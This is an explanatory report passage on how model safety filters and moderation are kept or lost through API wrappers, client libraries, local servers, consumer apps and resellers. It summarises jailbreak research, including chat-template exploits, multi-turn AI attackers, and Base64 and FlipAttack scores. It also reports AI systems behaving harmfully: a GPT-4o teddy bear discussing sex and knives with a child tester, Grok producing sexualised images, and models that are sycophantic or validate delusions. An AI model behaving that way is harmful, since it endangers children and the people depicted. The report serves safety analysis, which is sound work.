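Wrappers can also drop the developer's setting and send nothing, so Google's default applies. When that default was medium, a developer who had asked for the strictest level got a weaker filter, and one who had turned the filters off for a crime novel found them on again. Now that the default is off, dropping a strict setting removes the whole filter, as an override does. A module like Drupal's can go from filtered to unfiltered without any change to its code when a site owner selects a newer model.

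Forwarding the setting doesn't guarantee the same filtering on every model either, because Google ties each version of the filters to a version of the model. After the September 2024 update, a developer posting on Google's cloud forum as ChrisMICDUP sent Gemini 1.5 Pro's -001 and -002 versions the same message, which contained strong obscenities and a threat to kill. On -001, the filters rated it high for harassment and dangerous content and stopped the reply. On -002, they rated it low for harassment and negligible for dangerous content. Only the `BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE` threshold would block a low rating. This is one user's report of one message, but a reply on the forum also gave the likely explanation that the filters had changed along with the model.

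Google can also limit a wrapper's override. On the cloud platform, not every customer can use `BLOCK_NONE` with stable models, and LibreChat advises administrators in its configuration template to ask Google for access or switch to monthly invoicing. The newest version of the Gemini API lists `off` among its thresholds but not `BLOCK_NONE`, so maintainers who hard-coded `BLOCK_NONE` may have to update their code.

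### Why maintainers turn the filters off

Wrappers usually switch off the filters because the filters block harmless requests. GeminiProChat adopted `BLOCK_NONE` in a contributed change titled *add safetySettings, set block_none*, which the contributor described as fixing an error. The test case was the Chinese for "tell a joke".

One of Google's own code samples, for example, prompts Gemini 2.5 Flash to be as mean as possible and list five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. With every category at the strictest threshold, the filter blocks the reply as harassment, although the only target is the universe. The sample output shows a medium probability of harassment (0.72 out of 1), so the default of early 2024 would have blocked the reply too, but `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH` would have let it through.

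Maintainers can justify switching off filters more easily for translation than for jokes. PyVideoTrans uses Gemini to transcribe and translate the speech in videos, and its *Gemini Safety Filtering* explains that users may see errors because Google blocks the response. A translator has to reproduce whatever the speaker said, including insults and threats. The user already has the video, so blocking a subtitle does little to protect them and leaves a gap in the transcript.

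Fiction raises a similar difficulty, since a classifier given only a passage can mistake a villain's threats for real ones. Users of Google's developer forum have complained about blocked romance stories that the writer considered suitable for teenagers, and about problems with text in the form of a novel. But another developer on the forum asks how far to turn the filters up for a game on Roblox, a platform popular with children. A wrapper with one fixed filter setting can't suit both the fiction writers and the Roblox developer.

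The argument from medicine depends on which Google service the wrapper uses. Google gives medical and historical discussions that mention violence as examples of content with a low probability of harm but high severity. Text with a low probability rating would have passed the old medium filter on the Gemini API, which considers only probability, but the cloud platform might have blocked it because it can also block text for high severity. A maintainer of a medical app therefore has a stronger case for loosening the filter on the cloud platform than on the Gemini API. The case was stronger still on the PaLM API, which filtered medical content by design.

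Moderation software may have the clearest need to turn filters off, because it has to read abusive posts to sort them from acceptable ones. In *Dear Vertex AI Experts*, a developer building such a system asked Google for permission to use `BLOCK_NONE` in all four categories on the cloud platform.

Turning the filters off doesn't always stop Gemini from blocking content. PyVideoTrans warns users that this can happen even under `BLOCK_NONE`, and suggests trying another model or sending less text at a time. In the forum thread *Safety settings 2025 Update?*, developers complained that `BLOCK_NONE` had stopped working. One found that `OFF` worked for a while and then failed too. Their reports don't establish whether the cause was a fixed filter, the model itself or a fault at Google's end.

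These accounts show that false blocks happened and annoyed people. None of them measures how often the filters blocked harmless text or how much harmful text they caught, so they can't show that the filters did more harm than good. Maintainers also hear more about false blocks than about missing filters, because users report the error message from a false block but see only an ordinary reply when a filter is missing.

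The reasons are most convincing for a program with one purpose. The maintainers of pyVideoTrans know that their software translates videos, so they can judge what a filter would add. One-api's maintainers can't know whether a given copy serves novelists or schoolchildren, so a false block in one user's app is a poor reason to remove the filter from everyone's. They could have left the field out, or used `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH`, which would have let through the joke about the universe while still blocking the content the classifier rated most likely to be harmful.

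Google later turned the filters off by default, which supports the maintainers' view that the old default was too strict for many developers. But Google made this change for newer models, which it considered inherently safer, while a wrapper that sent `BLOCK_NONE` in early 2024 removed the filter from models that Google still thought needed one. Developers can also replace Google's default by choosing their own threshold, which a wrapper with a fixed value prevents.

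### Filters on generated images

Google lets developers configure the filter for Imagen, one of its image generators, in their code through an object called `ImagenSafetySettings`. As with text, a wrapper can forward, drop or replace the developer's choice.

Imagen's settings are separate from Gemini's, so a wrapper that handles one correctly may still ignore the other. Gemini's own image models, which Google calls Nano Banana, take the same thresholds as its text models. A developer who moves from Imagen to Nano Banana therefore has to set the old level of strictness in different fields. If the wrapper passes on only the prompt and the model's name, Google's default applies.

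A permissive default chosen for chat can also apply to image models. New-api's settings file lists several Gemini image models but has no separate filter setting for them, only the entry that sends `OFF`.

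## Do third-party libraries and copied APIs include moderation?

In eight third-party libraries with documented support for OpenAI's moderation endpoint, moderation is a separate call, so an app can chat with a model without screening anything. Adding moderation takes more work in apps that run downloadable models on a local server, because OpenAI's classifier doesn't come with those models.

### What a moderation endpoint takes in and returns

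OpenAI's moderation endpoint checks text and images for 13 categories of harm, which OpenAI's *Moderation* lists under harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Each category gets a true-or-false flag and a score between 0 and 1 for the classifier's confidence that the input belongs there. The overall flag is a field called `flagged`. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the classifier flags it only for violence.

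Only six of the 13 categories work on images. If an app sends an image without text, the endpoint doesn't check the other seven, which include hate and sexual content involving minors, but still returns a score of 0 for each. The result lists which inputs each score applies to, so a developer can tell an unchecked category from a clean one if the library passes the list on. OpenAI tells developers never to send suspected child sexual abuse images to this classifier, and offers approved organisations a different one.

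OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the classifier, so developers who set their own cut-off, such as blocking self-harm scores above 0.4, may have to adjust it later. The free service has rate limits, according to OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers*. An extra call also adds a delay.

### Why support doesn't mean use

With OpenAI's official Python library, the homework app could screen a student's question like this:

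```python
check = client.moderations.create(
    model="omni-moderation-latest", input=question)

if check.results[0].flagged:
    answer = "Please ask your teacher about this."
else:
    answer = client.responses.create(
        model="gpt-6.2-astra", input=question).output_text
```

The first statement sends the question to the classifier, and the `if` acts on the result. A developer who writes only the final statement has a working app with no moderation. One who writes the first statement but forgets the `if` adds a delay and still screens nothing. Even the full version checks only the question, and checking the model's answer would take another call.

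The developer also has to decide how the app should respond to flagged text. The violence category covers text that depicts death or injury, so the classifier could flag a history question about trench warfare. It can also flag a refusal that discusses the harmful request. OpenAI therefore advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy instead of blocking automatically. A library can't choose well for every app, so its maintainers have a fair reason to leave moderation off by default.

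OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists an option, added on 4 June 2026, to request moderation scores in the same call as the answer. This saves a request, but the model still receives the question. An app that makes a separate moderation call can block the question before it reaches the model.

Moderation can also fail during a combined call, and the reply may then contain an error instead of scores. OpenAI's sample code checks for the error and stops. An app that only checks whether `flagged` is true could treat the missing result as a clean one and show the answer.

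Some third-party software makes the moderation decision easier. Mozilla.ai, which develops open-source AI tools, has a library that calls OpenAI's moderation endpoint and reduces the result to valid or not valid, though the developer still has to call the check. According to its page *OpenAI moderation*, content fails if OpenAI flags it or if its highest category score exceeds a threshold. Because either condition is enough, the threshold can make the check stricter than OpenAI's but never looser. A stricter check would suit an app for young children better than one for history students.

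### Eight packages that offer moderation

The documentation for the eight third-party packages for reaching OpenAI's API describes a moderation call. Five are libraries for a particular language or platform: Go OpenAI (2025); async-openai, for Rust; ExOpenAI, for Elixir; openai-clj, a Clojure library documented on cljdoc; and AIKit, for the app-building platform 4D. The sixth is a connector just for moderation in the programming language Ballerina, described in *Module openai.moderations*. The last two are LiteLLM, which has a */moderations* call, and TrueFoundry, a commercial gateway with an equivalent route.

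| Package | Version or date | What it can screen | How a developer gets moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go OpenAI | 1.41.2, August 2025 | Text | Included |
| async-openai | 0.39.0 | Text and images | Optional component |
| ExOpenAI | 1.8.0 | Text and images | Included |
| openai-clj | 0.25.0 | Unclear | Included |
| 4D AIKit | Undated | Text and images | Included |
| Ballerina connector | 2024 | Unclear | Separate package |
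| LiteLLM | Undated | Text and images | Included, through OpenAI |
| TrueFoundry | Undated | Text and images | Included, through OpenAI |

In all eight packages, the developer's code has to make the moderation call. Five accept images as well as text, one accepts only text, and two are unclear.

Two packages make moderation slightly harder to reach than OpenAI's own libraries do. async-openai's *Crate async_openai* lists chat and moderation as separate optional features, so a project that enables only chat doesn't include the moderation code. In Ballerina, developers have to find and install a second package for moderation. Someone who has never heard of moderation is therefore less likely to come across it while writing a chat app.

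Go OpenAI has a larger gap. Version 1.41.2 lets an app send images to a model in a chat request, but its moderation request accepts only a single piece of text. If the homework app lets students photograph their worksheets, the library can send the photos to the model but can't send them to the classifier through its moderation function. OpenAI had introduced its image-capable classifier in September 2024, 11 months before this version came out. A Go developer could avoid this by switching to OpenAI's official library, which can screen both text and images. Later versions of Go OpenAI may have closed the gap, but apps using this version will still have it until their developers upgrade.

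The eight packages were chosen because they include moderation, so they can't show how many libraries lack it. The sample also leaves out some very widely used software, including LangChain, Spring AI, Vercel's AI SDK and the main community library for PHP. Still, missing support can't explain every unmoderated app, because developers using any of the eight could have made a moderation call.

Package counts and download figures don't measure how many apps screen text. A researcher could search public code for apps that call a chat endpoint and check whether they also call moderation. This would miss private apps, and it would wrongly count apps as unscreened if their developers had built their own filter, which OpenAI suggests as an alternative. OpenAI could produce a better estimate from its own records by counting the customers who use both endpoints.

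### How a library's design affects moderation

LiteLLM and TrueFoundry can send chat requests to several providers but list only OpenAI for moderation. If the homework app used LiteLLM to reach Claude, its developer could still have OpenAI classify each question. But the developer would need an account with a second company and would have to send it the students' text, which some schools might not allow. A developer who had chosen Anthropic for contractual or privacy reasons might therefore be unable to use the moderation call, even though the library includes it.

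Documentation examples also affect moderation because developers copy them. LiteLLM's example uses an older classifier, `text-moderation-stable`, and its sample result has 11 categories. It lacks two that OpenAI's current classifier includes, one for advice on committing illicit acts, such as shoplifting, and one for illicit acts that involve violence or weapons. LiteLLM's gateway uses the current classifier if the request doesn't specify one, so a developer who omits the field gets broader screening than one who copies the example.

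A library can also determine whether an app can use a new safety feature before the maintainers add it. Go OpenAI defines every field that a chat request may contain, and version 1.41.2 has none for requesting moderation scores because OpenAI launched that feature nine months later. A developer who stays on that version can't simply add the field, and the library's definition of a reply has no place for the scores. With async-openai, developers can send their own JSON (structured text) and receive the raw reply, so they don't need to wait for an update.

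Official libraries can also be slow to support moderation. In August 2026, OpenAI's sample code for JavaScript, Python, Go and Ruby set the moderation option like any other field. The Java sample had to add it as an extra property and search for the scores among the parts of the reply that the library didn't recognise. By November, the Java library could read the scores normally, but OpenAI's sample still added the option as an extra property.

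Third-party libraries can pass on filter results when a host produces them automatically. Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, has its own content filter. Go OpenAI, one such library, includes fields for the filter's findings in its chat replies, such as whether it detected a jailbreak attempt or blocked hateful content. Developers get these findings without a second call, but an app has to read the fields to use them.

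Cutting a library down can remove moderation by accident. GPTScript's *Chat completion client* (2025) is a modified copy of Go OpenAI that includes only the APIs needed by GPTScript, a scripting tool for language models. Seven other packages import the copy. If a tool like GPTScript doesn't call moderation, its maintainers have no reason to keep the function in their copy, and every project that relies on the copy lacks it too.

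### User identifiers and safety alerts

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* allows up to 128 characters for `safety_identifier` and marks the older `user` field as deprecated. Go OpenAI has both fields, and glopenai, a library for the Gleam language, has the new one. Both libraries make `safety_identifier` optional, so requests include it only if the developer supplies a value. Developers using async-openai can include the field in JSON they write themselves. Software that handles the request later may drop the value, as the translation tests showed.

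A library's examples can also lead developers to the wrong field. OpenAI PHP (2026), a community library with 41.6 million installs, shows a request with a `user_id` inside `metadata`. OpenAI describes `metadata` as a place where customers can store searchable information. A developer who copied the example could easily believe they had given OpenAI an identifier for tracing abuse, but OpenAI's safety guidance asks for `safety_identifier`.

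The mistake would become visible if a student misused the app. Since 23 June 2026, OpenAI has offered a dashboard that shows customers their blocked requests from the Responses interface by `safety_identifier` value. If the developer of the homework app hadn't sent those values, they would have to identify the student from the app's own records.

The safety identifier can also be lost when a developer adds voice to an app. OpenAI's interface for live conversations takes the identifier in an HTTP header, `OpenAI-Safety-Identifier`, instead of a request field. It doesn't carry over from the app's text requests, so the developer has to send it again for each voice session. A library may therefore handle identifiers correctly for chat but give developers no easy way to send them for voice.

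Some community libraries also support newer safety features besides moderation. Async-openai and openai-clj let developers retrieve safety alerts that OpenAI has issued for a project. In openai-clj, an alert identifies the model and the request, shows whether OpenAI paused it, and sometimes gives a reason. Async-openai can also retrieve warnings about an organisation's account and notices that OpenAI has deactivated it. However, an app still has to request the alerts, and someone has to read them.

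### Local servers and guard models

Programs such as vLLM, Ollama and llama.cpp run downloadable models on a developer's own machine and can accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a developer can often keep the same client library and change only the address it sends requests to. OpenAI PHP has a setting for this address. Async-openai is designed for OpenAI's API, but developers can also configure it for compatible providers.

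The new address normally applies to every call made through that client, including moderation. If the homework app moved to a local server, the first statement in the code above would send the question to that server for classification. A server without a moderation route would return an error, and the developer would probably notice. The quickest fixes are to delete the call or to ignore the error and continue, and both leave the app without moderation.

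A safer fix is to keep a second client that still sends moderation requests to OpenAI. This preserves the filter, but the students' questions then leave the developer's machine, which could defeat the purpose for a school that chose a local model to keep those questions private.

OpenAI runs its moderation model on its own servers, so a local server that copied the moderation API route would need another classifier to answer requests. Developers can use a guard model, a separate model trained to judge the text going into or coming out of the main one, such as Meta's Llama Guard. On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released two guard models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, built on its downloadable gpt-oss models.

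OpenAI lists these guards as separate models, so downloading gpt-oss alone doesn't include one. The developer has to download the guard, run it alongside the main model, and write code that sends it each question and answer. The numbers in the names give the approximate sizes in billions of weights. A computer that can barely run the main model might not be able to run even the smaller guard alongside it.

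Client libraries sometimes add features for local servers. Go OpenAI has a field that works only with vLLM and restricts the model's output to a list of choices the developer supplies. This could improve safety in a narrow task, such as sorting homework questions by subject, because the model couldn't return anything outside the list. It wouldn't help with open-ended tutoring, where a guard model would have to judge each answer.

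Meta's hosted Llama API takes less setup than running Llama yourself. Meta's *Moderations* describes a `/moderations` route with classifiers based on Llama Guard, which can check user input and model output. Meta runs these classifiers, so the developer doesn't need a machine large enough for two models. The app still has to call the route and act on the result, as with OpenAI's endpoint.

Meta's route has the same name as OpenAI's but a different format. OpenAI's takes text or images in a field called `input`, while Meta's requires a list of `messages`, which can come from the user, the assistant, a tool or the system prompt. A developer moving the homework app from OpenAI to Meta would therefore have to rewrite the moderation call as well as change its address. Sending the whole exchange could let the classifier use the question as context when it classifies the answer.

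## Which protections stay behind in the provider's own app?

A consumer chatbot and the API behind it are different products, even when they run the same model. Age checks, parental controls and the provider's own system prompt stay in the chatbot. Porting doesn't remove them, because the provider never offered them through the API. Even without these protections, the API gave more cautious answers than the app in some tests. The direction of the difference varied with the provider, the model and the kind of harm.

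### What the app adds

Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, describe the API as the provider's thinnest deployment of a model and the app as its fullest. The app can filter a message before the model receives it, stop a reply partway through, or add a helpline number.

| Protection | In the provider's app | For a developer using the API |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The provider writes one | None by default, but the developer can write one |
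| Age checks | The provider asks for or estimates the user's age | The developer has to build them |
| Parental controls | Parents manage a child's account | The developer has to build them |
| Crisis referrals | The model or the app offers a helpline | Only those the model writes itself |
| Extra filters | The provider can add them to the app | Varies, and may need a setting or a separate call |

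Even in the apps, the age checks are fairly weak. Steel and colleagues found that none of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI verified age at sign-up. Anthropic requires users to confirm that they are 18 or older, and asks for a face scan or identity document only if it later suspects they are younger. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026, using signals such as the time of day people use the app. Meta has made similar estimates since October 2025. Google lets parents turn on Gemini for children under 13 through a supervised account, which adds content filters.

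All these checks rely on the user having an account with the provider, and a student using the homework app doesn't need one. The developer may send OpenAI an end-user identifier, but it contains nothing about age.

Crisis referrals are harder to classify, because a model can learn to give them in training. When Steel and colleagues steered conversations towards self-harm, Claude's app offered a helpline or similar resource in 11 of 12. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved the same way through the API, so developers who use that model get the referrals without having to ask for them. Gemini's app offered a resource in only 5 of 12 conversations, while a recent Gemini model reached through the API did so in 9 of 12. In 3 of the 49 self-harm conversations with a referral, the model still produced the harmful content in full.

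The app made a much bigger difference with an older OpenAI model, ChatGPT-4o. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, grandiose beliefs or pseudoscience. Two research assistants graded the replies. ChatGPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API, where it also showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true. With ChatGPT-5, the app did somewhat worse than the API. OpenAI's documentation described both API models as versions for testing how ChatGPT behaves, so developers had good reason to expect them to match the app more closely.

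### What "Dual Standards" found

The most direct comparison of moderation is in *Dual Standards*, by Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026). In one week of October 2025, they sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the API and the web app. Twenty statements covered each of four topics (religion, politics, hate speech, and sexuality and gender), and the other 20 covered subjects such as violence and drugs. The statements ranged from a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square to a request for help killing a national leader.

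The researchers began every request by telling the model that it was an expert at responding to statements. Three judges then compared the two replies to each statement and decided which was more moderated. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a pair of human reviewers working together. "Moderated" covered warnings and evasive answers as well as refusals.

| Judge | Gemini: app more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: app more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
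|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

For the remaining statements, the judges found both replies equally moderated or neither moderated. All three judges found the app stricter for both providers, but they disagreed widely about how often. The human reviewers saw a difference in only 10 of Gemini's 100 pairs and 4 of ChatGPT's, too few to establish a direction. GPT-4o's split of 18 to 9 for Gemini could also be due to chance, since 27 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in eight.

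Only Claude's verdicts showed a large gap, and its verdicts on ChatGPT's replies matched the human reviewers' just 14% of the time. Length may explain part of the gap. Replies in ChatGPT's app averaged 2,752 characters, against 1,389 through the API, and a longer reply has more room for warnings. The judges' sharpest disagreements were usually over whether a caution counted as moderation when the reply also gave real information.

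Lipphardt and colleagues also ran a classifier that labelled each reply separately. It marked 86% of ChatGPT's app replies as moderated and 26% of its API replies, which agrees with the judges. For Gemini, it marked fewer of the app replies (78%) than of the API replies (89%). This difference between providers is not visible in the combined averages, which are 82% for the apps and 58% for the APIs. The study's evidence that the app is stricter than the API is therefore stronger for ChatGPT than for Gemini.

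Two details of the method make the cause hard to identify. The researchers sent the opening instruction as a system prompt through the API, but in the apps they had to type it into the user's message, where it has less authority. They also left Gemini's safety settings at Google's default, so the API probably ran without the adjustable filters. A developer who turned those filters on might have found a smaller gap or none.

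The difference also depended on the subject. By GPT-4o's count, Gemini's app was more moderated than its API seven times as often as the reverse on sexuality and gender. The API was more often the stricter one in the combined category of violence, drugs and crime. The study included no harmless questions for comparison, so it can't show whether the apps were more cautious about sensitive subjects in particular or about everything.

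### Results when the user keeps pushing

Single questions are a mild test of a product's protections. Steel and colleagues used an AI attacker that began with an innocent message and worked towards a harmful request over up to 20 turns. The requests covered six kinds of harm listed in a Canadian online safety bill, including self-harm by children, terrorism and non-consensual intimate images. The researchers tested each product in English and French in May and June 2026, and counted an attack as successful if the reply fully complied with the request.

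| Provider | Attacks that succeeded through the API | Attacks that succeeded in the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | 10% in English, 3% in French |
| Meta AI | Not tested | 5% |

ChatGPT's app looks much safer than its API, but the API tests used GPT-5.3-chat, while the app mostly served the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the more powerful GPT-5.5. The gap could come from the app's safeguards, the change of model or both. Gemini's app added no measurable protection. Claude's app could add little because the model itself refused nearly everything. For a developer choosing a model, the differences between providers in the API column matter more than most of the gaps between an API and its app.

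Meta AI's app-level filter blocked 87% of the conversations outright, often at the harmless opening message, which suggests that it would also frustrate ordinary users. Meta publishes its Llama Guard classifiers for developers but doesn't disclose whether Meta AI uses them, so a developer who adds Llama Guard to a Llama model can't tell whether the result matches Meta's own product.

Other tests found that apps did worse than APIs. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared seven chatbot systems with the closest available API models. One test measured sycophancy by describing a personal conflict from each side and checking whether the model agreed with whoever was telling the story. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 percentage points better through the API than in the app, and one version of Gemini 3 Flash scored 19 points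 better. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) used personality questionnaires and found lower hostility through the API for the seven models it compared, although the researchers had thought the apps might carry stronger restrictions.

The gap can also open after a model's release. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how strongly chatbots endorsed a pseudoscientific claim. In November 2025, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scored similarly through the API (74.8) and on the web (71.7). In the next round, the API still scored about 75, while the web average had fallen to 5.5. The model had the same name in both places, but whatever changed on the website had not reached developers using the API. Gemini's gap reversed between versions, with Gemini 2.0 Flash endorsing the claim more strongly through the API and Gemini 3 Pro more strongly on the web.

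### System prompts and chat templates

The app's system prompt is an obvious possible cause of these differences. CLIProxyAPI removed the system prompt from requests that had one, but an ordinary API request never contains the app's prompt. A developer who wanted the app's behaviour could try adding a published copy of the prompt to their requests.

Wang and colleagues tried adding published system prompts to the API versions of five models. The prompts made the API's answers less consistent from one run to the next, which brought them closer to the app's, but the average accuracy gap barely changed, going from 6.5 percentage points to 6.4. Changing the sampling settings didn't reproduce the app's behavior either. The published prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so these results don't show that system prompts are unimportant. They do suggest that copying a published prompt is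 a poor way to recover whatever else the provider built into its app.

The developer of a downloadable model can only recommend a system prompt and hope that other people use it. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with a default prompt that told the model to be helpful, respectful and honest, and to avoid harmful or illegal content. On 7 August 2023, Meta recommended removing the prompt as a default because it made the model refuse harmless questions, but kept the text as an example for developers who wanted it.

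Software that had copied Meta's code in July could therefore keep adding a safety prompt that Meta no longer recommended, while software written in September might have none. The later software would be following Meta's updated advice, but an auditor who compared it only with the original release would wrongly conclude that it had lost a safety feature in porting.

A downloaded model also needs a chat template, the pattern of markers that shows where each message begins and who wrote it. A provider's server adds these markers when a developer calls its API, but on a local server, the software that runs the model has to add them and can use the wrong ones.

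Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by using conversations in a particular template, so its refusals can depend on that template. Jiang and colleagues showed in *ChatBug* (2024) that attackers could exploit this dependence. They got harmful answers from eight safety-trained models by departing from the expected format or writing past the end of the user's turn. They studied deliberate attacks, so their success rates don't show how often a faulty port weakens refusals by accident. Their results still give developers a reason to retest refusals after changing the software that runs a model, even when the weights are identical.

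### The teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its tests of toys with built-in chatbots. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross et al., 2025) warned that such toys could have disturbing conversations with children. One of the worst was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. It told testers where to find knives and matches, and discussed sex at length. According to Futurism's *Bear Market*, the bear explained several kinks and then asked the tester, who was playing a child, which would be the most fun to explore.

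Kumma's default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access within days and told NPR (2025) that FoloToy had violated its policies, which forbid using its services to endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys and announced a safety audit. Before the end of November the bear was on sale again, and Futurism found that its owners could choose between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to run it.

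*Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that when PIRG retested the Kumma bear in December, it no longer explained kinks or how to light matches. In PIRG's 2026 tests, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). FoloToy had changed both the available models and its own safeguards, so these results don't show which change helped.

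Other toys still failed. The GoLabs AI Panda gave testers a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, which the company markets for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running. The filters on both toys became less reliable as conversations went on, so a manufacturer that tried only a few questions could have missed the problem. Belsky (2026) reported in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had withdrawn the toys PIRG flagged.

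Nothing in PIRG's tests suggests that a safety feature was lost when FoloToy built its bear on OpenAI's API. ChatGPT's protections for minors were never available to FoloToy through the API. Even ChatGPT had no age prediction until two months after the first report, although its terms already set a minimum age of 13. OpenAI, Meta and xAI all bar younger children from their own chatbots, yet PIRG built a simulated teddy bear on three providers' developer platforms in under 15 minutes each, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*.

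FoloToy could have used OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which covers sexual content. PIRG tested what the bear said, not its code, so it is unclear whether FoloToy called the endpoint and ignored the result or never called it. The endpoint would have helped less with the knives, because none of its categories obviously covers asking where a family keeps them, a question that is worrying only because it comes from a three-year-old. FoloToy needed rules written for small children, which OpenAI's general-purpose classifier did not provide.

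### Grok's image restrictions

In January 2026, xAI restricted image generation in one of its products but left it open in others. Users of the social network X had been asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) examined 20,000 images that Grok made on X between 25 December and 1 January. About half showed people, mostly women, in minimal clothing.

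On 9 January, xAI began requiring a paid subscription to make images with Grok on X. The separate Grok app still made them for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January, X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

The restrictions seem to have worked on X. AI Forensics found that by 13–14 January, fewer than 10% of Grok's images there showed people in minimal clothing, although the subscription rule may have contributed by changing who made images. People could still make far more explicit pictures, including full nudity, on Grok's website and in its app. Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reported that AI Forensics also examined 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that the overwhelming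 majority depicted nudity or sexual activity.

The difference remained two weeks later, when nine reporters tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Grok's public account on X was no longer producing large numbers of sexualised pictures, but the chatbot sometimes still made them when the reporters prompted it, even after they had warned it that the people shown did not consent.

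xAI put the new controls on Grok's public posts, where the criticism was loudest, and did not apply equally effective ones elsewhere. The website and app had not lost an earlier restriction, and no third-party port was involved, since X, the website and the app all belonged to Musk's companies. If xAI had changed the image model to refuse these edits, or filtered its output before it reached any product, the restriction could have covered all three.

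### Why API customers might need more latitude

Providers have a good reason not to apply exactly the same restrictions to API customers as to app users. Some legitimate work involves material that a public chatbot should handle cautiously. For example, Lipphardt and colleagues planned to use Gemini 2.5 Flash as another judge of moderated replies, but the API blocked every attempt for safety reasons.

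Researchers who study abusive posts have the same difficulty. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) tested whether models could identify harmful posts on the social network Bluesky, but Microsoft's and Google's content filters blocked some of the posts before the models could answer. The researchers counted each blocked post as one the model had identified as harmful. This was a reasonable workaround, but part of the score therefore measures the provider's filter instead of the model.

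App-style age checks would make little sense for a program that sorts a million posts overnight with no user present. A company that sells software to hospitals may know far more about its users than OpenAI could infer from how they type. These customers need to be able to replace the app's protections with their own.

Lipphardt and colleagues go further and consider the stricter app unfair, because people without programming skills or money for API fees get less information. That objection is reasonable for an adult asking about history or religion. It has little force for a toy, where a small child is using the less restricted version.

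The case for latitude therefore justifies letting developers loosen protections, but not leaving them to build every protection for children from scratch. A provider that already runs teen settings in its app could offer them to developers as an option. FoloToy could have switched them on for the bear, and the researchers sorting Bluesky posts could have left them off.

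## Does the same model behave as safely through a reseller or another host?

A model can behave more or less safely through a reseller or another host than through its provider, and developers can't tell which to expect from its name. The most detailed audit compared three unofficial "shadow APIs" with the official ones and found that the models behaved more safely in some cases and less safely in others. Some of the resellers' models seemed to be substitutes, but others passed identity checks and still behaved differently from the official versions.

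### How researchers found 17 shadow APIs

Shadow APIs attract people who can't use the official service because of its price, its payment methods or where they live. OpenAI's API, for example, isn't directly available in China, Russia or Iran. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for these resellers in the code that researchers publish with their papers. Most of the team works at CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre.

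They began with the 2,113 papers from ICLR 2024 and ACL 2024 that had public code. The code for 92 of these papers called a language model through an API, and 21 of those 92 used at least one shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, collected any new reseller addresses, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared. They found 17 services and 187 papers that used them, including 116 accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Because the search started from academic code, it may have missed resellers that mainly serve businesses or app developers.

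Individuals who didn't disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the team wrote up its results. Customers pay for the reseller's credentials instead of opening their own account with the provider. So if a request does reach OpenAI, the company sees only the reseller's account, and suspending that account cuts off all of the reseller's customers.

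### Safety scores went up and down

Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three services in depth, which they call A, E and H. They chose them for their popularity, public access and range of models. Service E combines more than 54 suppliers and openly labels some of its offerings as reverse-engineered or degraded. The team bought only offerings labelled official, so other customers of E may get worse ones.

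For the safety tests, the team sent harmful requests to GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-Chat through each reseller and through the official API. The requests came from two standard collections, JailbreakBench (100 requests) and a 50-request subset of AdvBench. The team applied four published jailbreak techniques. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful answers.

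| Model | Requests and technique | Official API | Resellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | JailbreakBench, Base64 | 0.02 | 0.04 at A |
| GPT-5-mini | AdvBench, Base64 | 0.01 | 0.05 at A |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | JailbreakBench, FlipAttack | 0.90 | 0.67 to 0.68 at all three |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | AdvBench, FlipAttack | 0.95 | About 0.82 at all three |

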